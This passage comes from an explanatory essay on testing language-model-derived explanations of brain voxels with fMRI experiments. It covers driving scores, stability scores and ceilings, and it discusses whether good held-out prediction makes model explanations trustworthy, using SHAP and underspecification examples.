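| Laughter | 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
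| Rejection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Time | 2.25 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Death | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Hair and clothing | 1.30 | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Emotion | 0.41 | 0.16 | −0.11 |
| Surprise | 1.38 | 0.47 | −0.14 |
| **Mean** | **1.49** | **0.53** | **0.26** |

The ceiling is an attempt to say how large the driving score could have been. The encoding models often predicted absurdly strong responses to the new stories, sometimes more than ten standard deviations, because a paragraph packed with one topic is unlike anything in the training stories. Antonello and colleagues capped each momentary prediction at a plausible value and recomputed the predicted driving score $d_{\text{pred}}$. They then scaled it down by the model's accuracy:

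$$d_{\text{ceiling}} = \frac{r_{\text{EM}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{single}}}} \; d_{\text{pred}}$$

Here $r_{\text{EM}}$ is the correlation between the encoding model's predictions and the recorded responses during the new stories. $r_{\text{single}}$ measures how well separate recordings of the same story agree, and dividing by its square root corrects for noise. The table uses a cap of two standard deviations, which gives a mean ceiling of 0.53, and the mean measured score is 49% of that ceiling. Caps of three and four standard deviations raise the mean ceiling to 0.71 and 0.83, so the mean measured score falls to 37% and 32% of the ceiling.

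The ceiling is a rough estimate, not a true upper limit, and four of the 17 voxels scored above their own. For "food preparation" the noise-corrected correlation was 1.17, although no correlation can exceed 1, because $r_{\text{single}}$ was only 0.08 for that voxel. Antonello and colleagues measured $r_{\text{single}}$ on a single story, and a voxel that responds to cooking would have little to respond to in a story without any. The ceiling also falls when the encoding model is inaccurate, so a high percentage can result from a low ceiling. The safest reading is that the phrases produced between a third and a half of the effect one could expect from the encoding models, in the only person with enough data for this estimate.

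The success rate also comes from a favourable sample of voxels, which had passed a prediction test, ranked near the top for agreement between two models and then been chosen by hand. Antonello and colleagues checked some untargeted voxels to which SASC had given the same phrases. The stories drove these too, with a mean score of 0.14 compared with 0.19 for the targeted voxels. The researchers attribute the gap to the example words in the prompts, which came from the targeted voxels and narrowed the topic more than the phrase did.

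### Known brain regions

Some larger brain regions have established functions that an explanation can be compared with, while single voxels do not. Antonello and colleagues used separate scans to locate eight such regions in S02. They explained each region by the same method, using predictions averaged over all its voxels and both language models. Each region responded more to the paragraphs written for it (p < 0.05 after correction).

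Several phrases matched what neuroscientists already believed about the regions. The phrase for the extrastriate body area, which responds to pictures of bodies, was "body parts", and the phrase for the parahippocampal place area was "scenes and settings". But the phrase for the occipital face area was "conversational transitions", which has no obvious connection with faces, and the paragraphs written from it still raised the area's response. So a phrase can pass the scanner test without describing the function a region is known for.

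The hardest test involved three regions that all respond to places: the retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area. In the first round, the phrases used to explain them were "travel and location names", "scenes and settings" and "direction and location descriptions". Each region responded to the paragraphs written for all three, so the phrases were accurate but did not distinguish the regions from one another.

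For a second round, Antonello and colleagues looked for phrases that should activate one region while suppressing the other two. They now used "location names" for the retrosplenial cortex, "unappetizing foods" for the parahippocampal place area and "spatial positioning and directions" for the occipital place area. They also told GPT-4 what to leave out. For example, a paragraph for the retrosplenial cortex had to name places without giving directions. The two usually occur together in natural speech, so an ordinary story could hardly have separated them.

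In S02, the method worked for two of the three regions. Location names selectively activated the retrosplenial cortex, and text about unappetising foods selectively activated the parahippocampal place area. But text about spatial positioning and directions activated all three regions, so the method failed to separate the occipital place area from the others. In S03, it worked for all three. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* (2026), a summary by two of the study's co-authors, reports that the method "teased the three apart" and doesn't mention the failure in S02.

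A similar attempt on five regions of the brain's language network mostly failed. Antonello and colleagues wrote text to raise each region's response above the average of the other four in two people, S02 and S03, but the differences were generally small. The five regions responded much alike within each person, but their responses differed considerably between the two people. They also searched the prefrontal cortex for small regions that nobody had mapped before.

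### What a raised response proves

The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation on held-out data because the researchers chose what the person would read. If a voxel responds more to paragraphs that GPT-4 was told to write about cooking, something in those paragraphs causes the response. The timing supports this, since the response to the top word sequences peaked about six seconds after they appeared, the usual delay for blood flow, and there was no sign that one paragraph's effect spilled over into the next.

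A positive driving score means that text about the named topic produced a larger average response than text about sixteen other topics. A phrase can pass this test without being the best description of the cause, so Microsoft Research's statement that the region "lights up only if the explanation is right" is too strong. Antonello and colleagues give an example of a phrase that may be too narrow, "birthdays", which scored 0.26 in S02. They would be surprised to find a patch of cortex devoted to birthdays and think the voxel probably responds to something more general, such as social gatherings. A paragraph about a birthday party would raise its response in either case.

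The phrase could also name something that merely accompanies the cause. A paragraph about cooking is full of hands, tools and instructions, so the "food preparation" voxel might respond to skilled work with the hands rather than to food. The comparison could not have distinguished the two, because none of the other sixteen topics for S02 was manual work. Testing this would require a paragraph about manual work that doesn't involve food, such as carpentry.

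In a further experiment, Antonello and colleagues paired voxels whose phrases were unrelated, then wrote one paragraph for the first phrase, one that combined both, and one for the second. The voxels generally responded when their own topic was present, whether or not the unrelated topic was there too. This counts against the idea that a phrase works only because of the topics that usually appear with it, although the experiment tests only the combinations that somebody thought to write.

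In the other experiment, Antonello and colleagues took topics that tend to occur together, such as relationships, dialogue and introspection, and had the language model write about one while avoiding the others. The resulting patterns of brain activity were fairly consistent between people but differed from the patterns before the topics were separated. So some of the original response to "relationships" must have come from the dialogue and introspection that accompanied it.

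A negative score is not conclusive either. S01 and S03 each saw only two paragraphs per phrase, and one voxel's signal is so noisy that a correct phrase can get a negative score. Even with six stories, a score of −0.10 for "hair and clothing" could mean that the phrase is wrong or that the effect is too small to measure.

### How much of a voxel one phrase covers

A phrase from SASC covers only the strongest predicted response, so it can leave out much of what a brain region responds to. In S02, both "scenes and settings" and "unappetizing foods" raised the response of the parahippocampal place area. Each phrase passed its test, but either one alone would describe the region poorly.

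To measure how much a single description misses, Antonello and colleagues used yes-or-no questions. Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, had compiled 606 questions that a language model can answer about a short passage, such as whether it mentions time. An encoding model that uses the answer to one question is as close as a predictive model can come to a one-phrase explanation. Antonello and colleagues compared the held-out predictions of such single-question models with those of a full model:

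| | S01 | S02 | S03 | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.056 |
| Full model | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.133 | 0.104 |

The reported average for one question does not match the mean of the three values beside it, which is 0.050. With either figure, the correlation for one question is about half that of the full model. Because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, one question explains only about a quarter as much variance. The full model did better in 79% of voxels, so in about a fifth of them a single question did as well or better, at least at this level of noise.

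The comparison tests SASC's phrases only indirectly. A yes-or-no answer is the same for a passing mention of soup and a page of recipes, and a phrase written for one voxel may fit it better than a question from a general list. Still, a loss this large in all three people is hard to explain by the format alone. Antonello and colleagues take the loss as evidence that many voxels are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

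If so, more than one phrase should raise a voxel's response. Antonello and colleagues tested sixteen voxels with two phrases each, over two stories per person. For S02, both phrases came from SASC, in cases where its summaries of the top word sequences suggested two distinct themes. For S03, each phrase came from a different encoding model of the same voxel. Generally only one of the two phrases raised the voxel's response. The researchers attribute this to SASC relying too heavily on the very top sequences, and they suggest summarising a wider range.

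The result for S03 is relevant to the Rashomon effect. When two encoding models of the same voxel led to different phrases, the phrases were usually not equally valid, and the difference could be detected in the fMRI scans. The evidence is limited to eight voxels and two stories, but it suggests that some disagreements between good models can be tested by experiment.

A readable explanation can recover the lost accuracy if it uses more than one phrase. Singh and colleagues selected 35 of their 606 questions and fitted a model that gives each voxel a weight for every question. Across eight people, including five whose data were not used to select the questions, the model predicted held-out responses 12% better on average than encoding models built on LLaMA. Each weight has a plain meaning, such as how strongly the voxel responds when the text mentions a location. So the one-phrase explanation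 is less accurate more because it is short than because it is in words. The drawback of the longer explanation is that it is a list of 35 numbers for each voxel.

Singh and colleagues also used generative causal testing to check those weights. They prepared two hours of synthetic stories with paragraphs for each of the 35 questions and measured S02's responses, reusing some earlier recordings where the topics matched. For each question, they computed the correlation across the cortex between the weights and the measured responses. The mean correlation was 0.16, and 33 of the 35 correlations were positive. In the best-predicted 1% of voxels, the mean was 0.43, although only eight questions were individually significant there. These figures compare maps of the whole cortex, so they do not confirm or revise the driving scores of the original 51 voxels. Microsoft Research announced in June 2026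 that *Nature Neuroscience* had accepted the original study, but its summary gives no new driving scores for those voxels.

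## Which explanations held up in the fMRI experiment

In S02, text about measurements raised the response of its target voxel by 0.79 standard deviations. Text about time raised the response of its target by only 0.16, and the response to text about surprise was slightly lower than the response to the other topics. Antonello and colleagues looked for properties that separate the phrases that worked from those that did not, and they write in their abstract that explanatory accuracy is "closely related" to the predictive power and stability of the encoding models. The evidence for stability comes from all three people, but the evidence for predictive power comes from 17 voxels in one person and is based on a different measure of accuracy from the held-out score.

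### Paragraphs that missed the topic or failed to move the model

A good phrase could fail because GPT-4 wrote a poor paragraph for it. To check this, Antonello and colleagues had a language model judge what fraction of the three-word sequences in each paragraph were relevant to the phrase. The correlation between this matching score and the driving score averaged −0.05. Every paragraph matched its phrase well, so off-topic paragraphs are unlikely to explain the failures. For the same reason, the low correlation does not show that relevance is unimportant.

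They also tested descriptive accuracy by calculating how strongly each paragraph drove the encoding model. The correlation between this predicted driving score and the measured one averaged 0.19.

That average probably combines very different correlations for the three people. An appendix describes the correlation as good in two of them, and a table gives 0.67 for S02. If 0.67 is one of the three averaged values, the other two must add up to about −0.10. If one of those was also clearly positive, the other must have been clearly negative.

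Seventeen voxels per person is a small sample for any of these figures. The usual approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ over $n$ cases is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With $n = 17$, a correlation has to exceed 0.48 before its interval excludes zero. Averaging over three people narrows the intervals slightly, to about −0.34 to 0.25 for the matching score and −0.11 to 0.46 for the predicted driving score. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the voxels as independent even though each person's voxels all responded to the same few stories.

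Individual phrases in S02 failed in different ways. The paragraphs on death and emotion had the lowest predicted driving scores of the 17, at 0.33 and 0.41, so their poor results in the scanner were expected. But the encoding models predicted scores of 1.38 for "surprise" and 1.30 for "hair and clothing", and both measured scores were negative. "Time" had the second-highest predicted score, 2.25, but its measured score was only 0.16. For these three phrases, the explanation described the model well enough, and the failure came from a mismatch between the model and the brain or from noise in the scans.

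Overlap between topics also lowers the score. Antonello and colleagues found that many voxels responded to related paragraphs as well as their own, for example to directions, measurements and locations. Those related paragraphs form part of the baseline. Suppose a voxel's response rises by $\Delta$ for its own topic and by the same amount for $k$ of the other sixteen. Its driving score is then

$$d = \Delta\left(1 - \frac{k}{16}\right)$$

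so four equally effective neighbours remove a quarter of the effect. S02's list included emotion, emotional expression, laughter, negativity, surprise and rejection, and a correct phrase from that group would tend to score below an equally correct phrase with no neighbours. However, overlap of this sort can't make a score negative.

The writing of the stories mattered too. For S02, Antonello and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for several words related to the phrase with one that asked for a first-person story with a plot and characters. The related-words prompt worked noticeably better. Driving also varied widely from story to story within the same person, and the encoding model can't have caused any of that variation because it was the same throughout.

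### The stability score

Of the factors that Antonello and colleagues examined, the stability score correlated most strongly with success. This score measures how closely the LLaMA and OPT encoding models agree about a voxel, and its correlation with the driving score was strongly positive in all three people. A plausible reason is that SASC derived each phrase from the LLaMA model's top sequences, and the phrase is less likely to describe a quirk of LLaMA when the OPT model agrees with the LLaMA model. Researchers can also compute the score from the original scans before deciding which explanations to test in the scanner.

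Any one person's correlation is imprecise. Even a value of 0.7 over 17 voxels would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.88. The consistency across people is more persuasive, since one person's scanner noise cannot produce a correlation in another's data. It supports a ranking among the voxels tested, but it doesn't establish how high the score has to be before a phrase is likely to work, or whether agreement in predictions is the right kind of agreement.

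In its summary, Microsoft Research writes that the explanations were most trustworthy where the prediction models were "strongest", then adds in parentheses that the scanner confirmed a model's explanation more reliably the more stable the model was. Most readers would take "strongest" to mean most accurate, and so would mistake a result about stability for one about predictive power.

The two properties do overlap. If two models each correlate at $b$ with the same response, the limits on three correlations derived earlier imply that the models correlate with each other at no less than

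$$b^2 - (1 - b^2) = 2b^2 - 1$$

At $b = 0.9$ the minimum is 0.62, so two very accurate models have to agree to some extent. At $b = 0.35$, the mean held-out correlation of the 1,500 voxels from which the researchers drew the 51, the minimum is −0.76, which is too low to be a useful constraint. The limit strictly applies to predictions for the same passages, whereas the stability score uses short word sequences out of context. Even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake. The stability result therefore can't replace a test of predictive power.

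### How well predictive power tracks success

Neither the latest version of the study nor the earlier one, which called the method GEM-V, compares success with held-out accuracy. Both compare it with the match between paragraph and phrase, the predicted driving score and the stability score. The obvious way to test held-out accuracy would be to correlate each voxel's held-out score on the original stories with its driving score.

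The closest substitute is in the table that Antonello and colleagues later added for S02. Across the 17 voxels, the driving score correlates at 0.50 with $r_{\text{EM}}$, the encoding model's accuracy on the new stories. They don't report an interval, but the formula above gives 0.03 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be strong or close to zero.

There is a further difficulty, because both quantities come from the same scans. Take the simplest case, in which the model predicts a rise of $\Delta$ during the voxel's own paragraphs and no change at any other time. If those paragraphs take up a fraction $p$ of the time, the covariance between prediction and response is $p(1-p)\,\Delta\, d_v$ and the standard deviation of the prediction is $\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing gives

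$$r_{\text{EM}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{d_v}{\sigma_y} = \frac{4}{17}\,d_v$$

for seventeen paragraphs of equal length and a response with variance 1. In this case the model's accuracy would simply be the driving score in other units. The two would correlate perfectly across voxels, whatever the models' accuracy on the original stories.

The overlap is only partial because real predictions rise and fall during every paragraph. It can account for at most about 0.06 of an average voxel's accuracy of 0.24, and for up to 0.19 of the 0.31 for "measurements". The shared data therefore inflate the correlation somewhat, especially for the voxels with the largest driving scores. Held-out scores from the original stories would not have this problem.

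The table's other correlation, 0.67 between the predicted and measured driving scores, looks firmer, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.87. Much of it depends on the "measurements" voxel, which has the highest predicted and measured scores. Without that voxel, the correlation falls to 0.49, and the interval, from −0.01 to 0.79, just includes zero.

The correlation also depends on impossibly large predictions. In S02's real recordings, two standard deviations was the 99th percentile of the response and four was about the most that a single session produced, yet the encoding models often predicted more than ten for the new stories. Recomputing the correlation from the capped predictions in the same table gives 0.57 with a cap of four standard deviations, and 0.35 (interval −0.15 to 0.71) with a cap of two. The tighter cap discards real information about which topics a model favours most, so 0.35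 may be too low. But much of the apparent link between predicted and actual success comes from differences among the impossibly large predictions.

The held-out score does not help identify such predictions, because the held-out stories were ordinary, like the training stories, whereas the scanner test used paragraphs that each focused heavily on one topic.

Poor prediction did accompany poor results in one failed experiment. Antonello and colleagues tried to produce a checkerboard pattern of activity in S02's prefrontal cortex, using an algorithm that normally reconstructs language from brain scans. They gave the algorithm the target pattern as though it were a real scan, had ChatGPT tidy the resulting text, and presented it in the scanner. The text did not reliably produce the pattern, and the encoding model predicted the responses to it far less accurately than those to the phrase-based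 stories. The comparison is weak because it involves only two decoded stories and six ordinary ones. The decoded text was also hard to follow, and the researchers suspect the brain may be unable to produce a checkerboard at all.

Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They fitted new encoding models to a later language model, LLaMA-3 70B, and used the weights to steer that model's writing towards text that should excite eight brain regions. They then checked whether the text raised the predictions of the study's main encoding models. It did for S02 but not for S03, although the new encoding models had predicted S03 better, with a mean held-out correlation of 0.145 against 0.106. Antonello and colleagues attribute the failure to peculiarities of LLaMA-3 70B. Nobody read this text in a scanner, so the result concerns only what transfers from one model to another. Still, the more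 accurate set of models gave the less transferable result, and the problem showed up when they checked agreement between models.

### Voxels that never reached the scanner

The experiment could not fully show whether predictive power or stability indicates how accurate an explanation is, because Antonello and colleagues used both to choose the voxels. Every tested voxel had passed the cut-off for predictive power on held-out data and ranked among the 40 most stable of the 500 sampled from that person. They then chose the final voxels by hand from this group.

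The screening was sensible because scanner time is expensive and the study mainly aimed to show that the method can work. But we can't tell how much the screening helped, because nobody has scanned people reading text written for unstable or poorly predicted voxels. Of the 51 phrases for voxels that passed the screening, 41 came out positive, and phrases for the other voxels might have done equally well.

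Selection of this kind usually hides a relationship rather than inventing one. Suppose stability and success correlate at $\rho$ across all 500 voxels, and selection shrinks the spread of stability scores to a fraction $u$ of what it was. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among the selected voxels will be

$$r = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + u^2\rho^2}}$$

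With $\rho = 0.6$ and $u = 0.5$, $r$ is only 0.35. The strong correlation with stability is more impressive because it appeared among only the top 40 voxels, and it may be stronger still across all 500. For the same reason, a weak correlation with held-out accuracy among these 40 would not have been good evidence against predictive power.

The formula holds only if the straight line continues below the cut-off, which it may not. Success might level off, so that a voxel of middling stability does about as well as the worst of the 40. Or it might collapse below some threshold, making a cut-off essential. These possibilities would lead to different advice about which explanations to trust, but we cannot tell them apart using only data from the top of the range.

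The untargeted voxels that shared a phrase with a targeted voxel are the closest thing to a comparison group, but the researchers matched them by phrase and did not set out to compare stable voxels with unstable ones.

### The search of the prefrontal cortex

A larger experiment in two of the same people used stability more explicitly as a filter. Antonello and colleagues wanted to find small specialised regions at the front of the brain, which are easy to miss when researchers average scans over a group. They marked out 582 circular patches across the prefrontal cortex in S02 and 535 in S03, and derived a phrase for each patch. They discarded every patch with a stability score below 0.6, used keywords to sort the remaining phrases into four common themes, and wrote new stories on those themes.

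| | S02 | S03 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate patches | 582 | 535 |
| Stability score of at least 0.6 | 73 | 128 |
| Responded significantly to their theme | 47 | 21 |
| Share of the stable patches | 64% | 16% |

The themes were one person recognising or noticing another ("the guard spotted us"), dialogue ("said", "told"), times of day and numerical measurements. Many of the patches that responded were in similar places in the two people. For instance, the dialogue patches were near the right-hand counterpart of Broca's area, a region on the left involved in producing speech. This consistency is some evidence that the phrases correspond to real features of the cortex.

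Like the main experiment, the search did not test phrases for patches with stability scores below 0.6, so there is no success rate for less stable patches to compare with the 64% and the 16%. Those two rates also differ fourfold at the same cut-off, so a stability score of 0.6 does not guarantee a particular success rate. S03 had more stable patches than S02 and a slightly higher mean held-out correlation (0.17 against 0.15), but fewer than half as many patches that responded. Part of the difference may reflect scan noise or the amount of data, since both affect how many responses reach significance.

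The counts also overstate the number of separate findings, because the patches must overlap heavily. They averaged 1,019 voxels, each a cube 2.6 mm across, so 582 patches without overlap would fill about ten litres, several times the volume of a human brain. A single responsive area could therefore account for many of the 47.

### Whether a clean signal explains both

Signal quality could produce the correlation between stability and success without either one affecting the other. Gallant Lab's *Compute the explainable variance*, a tutorial on fMRI analysis, notes that voxels that respond very consistently when the same stimulus is repeated are good targets for encoding models. Two encoding models are more likely to learn the same pattern from a clean signal, which raises the stability score. A clean signal also makes a real response easier to detect in the follow-up scan, which raises the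 measured success rate. A noisy voxel might score lower on both measures even if the phrase explaining it were equally correct.

Across the 17 voxels in the table for S02, the correlation between a voxel's reliability (the $r_{\text{single}}$ of the ceiling calculation) and its driving score is only 0.07. This is a rough test, but it suggests that clean signal alone doesn't explain the driving scores. The "food preparation" and "communication" voxels are among the least reliable, with reliabilities of 0.08 and 0.07, but have the second- and third-highest driving scores. "Emotion" and "surprise" are more reliable than average, and both failed.

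The correlation of 0.07 between reliability and driving score is weaker evidence against the rival account than it seems. Its interval runs from −0.43 to 0.53, and the reliabilities cover only a narrow range, from 0.06 to 0.23. The reliabilities are also probably too low for "food preparation" and "communication", the two voxels whose noise-corrected accuracies were above 1. Leaving these two out raises the correlation to 0.33, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.72. Dropping voxels after seeing the results is a poor way to establish a finding, but it is a fair way to show how much the correlation depends on these two.

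Signal quality affects the model's accuracy. Reliability correlates at 0.55 with $r_{\text{EM}}$, even though the two come from different scans. Correcting $r_{\text{EM}}$ for reliability slightly raises its correlation with the driving score, from 0.50 to 0.55. This is not good evidence against the rival account, because the correction divides by the same doubtful reliabilities. Without the two impossible values, the corrected correlation is 0.38.

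The amount of scanning also affects how successful a phrase appears. Antonello and colleagues compared the responses to their paragraphs with the weights of the older encoding model, which was based on 985 common words. The average correlation was 0.25 for S02 (p = 0.014) and 0.09 for S03 (p = 0.21). The older model had predicted S03 slightly better than S02 (0.101 against 0.095), so its accuracy doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that S02 read six stories and S03 read two.

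The table does not list the stability scores, so readers cannot use it to check whether stability still predicts success among equally reliable voxels. That comparison would test the rival account directly. Antonello and colleagues have promised to release the new scans once a journal accepts the study, and the original scans are already public. Other researchers will then be able to compute stability, held-out accuracy, reliability and driving score for all 51 voxels. Testing the phrases of unstable voxels would still require new scans.

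## How far good prediction supports an explanation

Every voxel in the fMRI experiment had already passed a prediction test, so the results cannot show how much good prediction adds to an explanation. The belief that it adds a lot rests on a general argument that applies to any model:

1. A model with low error on held-out data is close to the true relationship between inputs and outcome.
2. A model that is close to the true relationship has the same structure.
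3. A faithful description of the model therefore describes the world.

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) state the first two steps together in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*. They write that a model that accurately predicts brain responses to a range of new stimuli "must use similar representations to the brain", and that researchers can then interpret the model to learn about the brain.

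### What a held-out score measures

Let $g(x)$ be the average outcome for input $x$, and write each outcome as $y = g(x) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero at every $x$ and has variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of a model $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - f(x))^2] = \sigma^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,(g(x) - f(x))] + \mathbb{E}[(g(x) - f(x))^2]$$

On new data the middle term is zero, because the noise is unrelated to both the inputs and the model. That leaves

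$$\mathbb{E}[(y - f(x))^2] = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}[(g(x) - f(x))^2]$$

The prediction error is the noise plus the model's average squared distance from the truth, so the first step of the argument is correct if we know the noise.

Without a noise estimate, a good model and a poor one can have the same held-out score. If an outcome has variance 1 and a model's squared error is 0.9, the model is perfect if the noise variance is 0.9, but has missed eight-ninths of what it could have predicted if the noise variance is 0.1. Comparing two models on the same data is easier because the noise adds the same amount to both errors, so it cancels in the difference. Held-out scores can therefore establish which of two models is closer to the truth without establishing that either is close.

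Brain researchers estimate the noise by repeating a stimulus. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth used a story that each person heard ten times. If $SP$ is the variance of the part of the response that repeats, $NP$ is the variance of the rest in a single hearing, and $N$ is the number of hearings averaged together, the highest correlation any model can reach is

$$CC_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1}{N}\dfrac{NP}{SP}}}$$

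If the noise has ten times the variance of the signal, the maximum correlation is 0.30 for a single hearing and 0.71 for the average of ten. A model that correlates at 0.3 would be about perfect by the first standard but less than halfway to the maximum by the second. The researchers found that their best encoding models came near the maximum in the higher auditory cortex and the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the brain, so the first step of the argument is fairly secure for those areas. But the noise estimate also has errors. In some voxels the model's correlation exceeded the estimated maximum, and the researchers never let that estimate fall below 0.25.

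The middle term disappears only if the test data are new. When a model has absorbed noise that the training and test data share, its test error makes it look closer to the truth than it is. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) found this fault in a well-known fMRI benchmark. People read passages of three or four sentences, and the scanner took one image after each sentence. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test data, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both. Brain signals change slowly, so neighbouring images resemble each other regardless of the text.

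Feghhi and colleagues built features that encoded only which images were close together in the same passage, and nothing about language. On the shuffled data, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. When the researchers kept each passage whole, the pattern of scores across GPT2-XL's layers almost reversed, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 between the shuffled and unshuffled scores. The encoding models behind "food preparation" avoid this fault because their test data came from separate stories.

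### When a close model has the same structure

Some descriptions of a model are averages of its predictions over the data. For these, closeness to the truth carries over. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the passages in a dataset are about food, and the description $D(f)$ is the model's average prediction for those passages minus its average for the others. If $d$ is the root of the average squared distance between $f$ and $g$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

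$$|D(f) - D(g)| \le \frac{d}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

If $d = 0.1$ and food appears in half the passages, the description is wrong by at most 0.2. That limit rises to 0.46 when food appears in 5% of passages, and to more than 3 when it appears in one per thousand. A good score therefore limits the error in descriptions of common inputs but barely limits it for rare ones. The weaker limit applies to SASC's phrases, because they come from the few word sequences with the highest predictions.

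*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) proves a similar result for SHAP, which it uses to measure how much each feature contributes to a model's bias. If two models make similar predictions on the data, observational SHAP must give similar results for both. Interventional SHAP breaks the correlations between features, so its guarantee requires similar predictions on a different distribution, which can include combinations of feature values that never occur in the data.

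Descriptions based on slopes have no such protection. Let the true relationship be $g(x) = x$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the model be

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The square of a sine wave averages one half, so the added ripple raises the mean squared error by only $0.01^2/2 = 0.00005$. Without noise, the model explains 99.94% of the variance. But its slope is

$$f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

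which swings between −9 and 11, while the true slope is always 1. At about 47% of inputs the model's slope is negative. Anyone who explained a single prediction by the slope at that point would often conclude that raising $x$ lowers the outcome. That would be a faithful account of the model and the opposite of the truth. Averaging again removes the problem, since the mean slope over the whole range is about 1.01. LIME would also give a slope near 1 if its neighbourhood were much wider than a single ripple, about 0.006.

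Few trained models ripple like this, and two curves that stay close together must have similar slopes if neither bends sharply. For smooth functions on the whole line, if $f - g$ never exceeds $a$ in size and its second derivative never exceeds $b$ in size, the slopes differ by at most $\sqrt{2ab}$. In the example, $a$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 10,000, which allows a difference of about 14. If $b$ were 1, the slopes could differ by at most about 0.14. A held-out score measures neither $a$ nor $b$, so researchers have to defend smoothness as an additional assumption.

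Smoothness does not help when features duplicate each other. Suppose two thermometers side by side always give the same reading, so $x_1 = x_2$ in every case, and both readings average zero. Three very simple models then make identical predictions on all the data:

| Model | Prediction at (3, 3) | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP | Prediction at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 3 and 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 |
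| $x_2$ | 3 | 0 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 3 | 6 and −3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 6 |

According to interventional SHAP, only the first thermometer matters in the first model, only the second matters in the next, and a higher reading on the second thermometer lowers the outcome in the last. Each explanation is faithful to its model. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that interventional scores for a linear model come purely from its coefficients, which the data do not determine here. Observational SHAP gives the same explanation for all three models, but it assigns importance to a thermometer even when the model does not use it.

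Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treat the observational scores as correct. They warn that Kernel SHAP, a widely used approximation that assumes independent features, can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model.

Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates cause almost as much trouble. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) gives an example in which nearly linear dependence between features allows many models to fit the outcome well with different formulas. Telling such models apart by their prediction errors can take a lot of data. Suppose the thermometers' readings differ by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01, the outcome depends on the first thermometer, and the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. Using the second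 thermometer instead raises the expected squared error by 0.0001. The difference between the two models' squared errors on a single case has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the held-out set needs about 160,000 cases before the expected gap reaches two standard errors.

A single well-chosen input would be far more informative. If somebody warmed only the first thermometer, the three models in the table would predict 3, 0 and 6. The fMRI researchers did something similar when they separated place names from directions.

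The last step of the argument can fail even when the model matches $g$ exactly and the description is faithful, because $g$ is the average outcome under the conditions in which the data were collected. A perfect model of the pneumonia records would still have made asthma look protective.

### Steadier rankings from more accurate models

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, ran an early experiment on whether explanations improve with accuracy. They took 25 real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and held out 30% of each for testing. They then trained models on smaller and smaller portions of the rest, which lowered the accuracy. At each size, they drew 200 random resamples, fitted the models to each one, and ranked the features by importance. Their importance measures ranged from logistic regression coefficients to SHAP and LIME applied to random forests and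 boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees.

Liu and Udell measured stability by comparing every pair of rankings, penalising disagreements about the top places most heavily. To combine the datasets, they sorted the models into three groups by F1 score, a measure of accuracy that allows for classes of unequal size. Rankings were more stable in the more accurate groups, and also tended to be more stable at higher accuracy within individual datasets. SHAP with boosted trees gave the most stable rankings when accuracy was low, but the plain coefficients of logistic regression gave the most stable rankings of overall feature importance when it was high. They therefore recommend the simpler method wherever several methods predict well.

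Their other measure, "trueness", also rose with accuracy, but it does not compare a method's ranking with the correct one, which nobody knew for these datasets. Liu and Udell instead recorded how often a method produced its own most common list of top three features. They reason that no ranking can occur more often than the most common one, so this frequency is an upper bound on how often the method finds the correct ranking. The bound is valid, but there is no matching lower bound. A method that gives its most common list 90% of the time may be right 90% of the time or never. For example, a method that always credited the first of two identical thermometers would get a perfect score, even though both provide the same information.

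The design also makes it hard to tell whether greater accuracy caused the improvement in stability. A larger training set makes models more accurate, but it also makes any estimate vary less from sample to sample. The standard error of a regression coefficient halves when the sample quadruples, even if the predictions hardly improve. Adding noise to the outcomes while keeping the sample size fixed would help separate the two effects. The experiment is good evidence that explanations from small samples and weak models are unstable, but it provides no evidence that stable explanations are correct.

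### Equal scores and different behaviour

The thermometer problem occurs throughout machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed then determine which of these models it returns.

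Their simplest case is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the case counts reveal only that difference. Suppose infections grow by 0.2 a day. That fits a disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and ten infectious days, and it also fits one with $\beta = 0.7$ and two infectious days. In this model the largest share of the population infected at one time is

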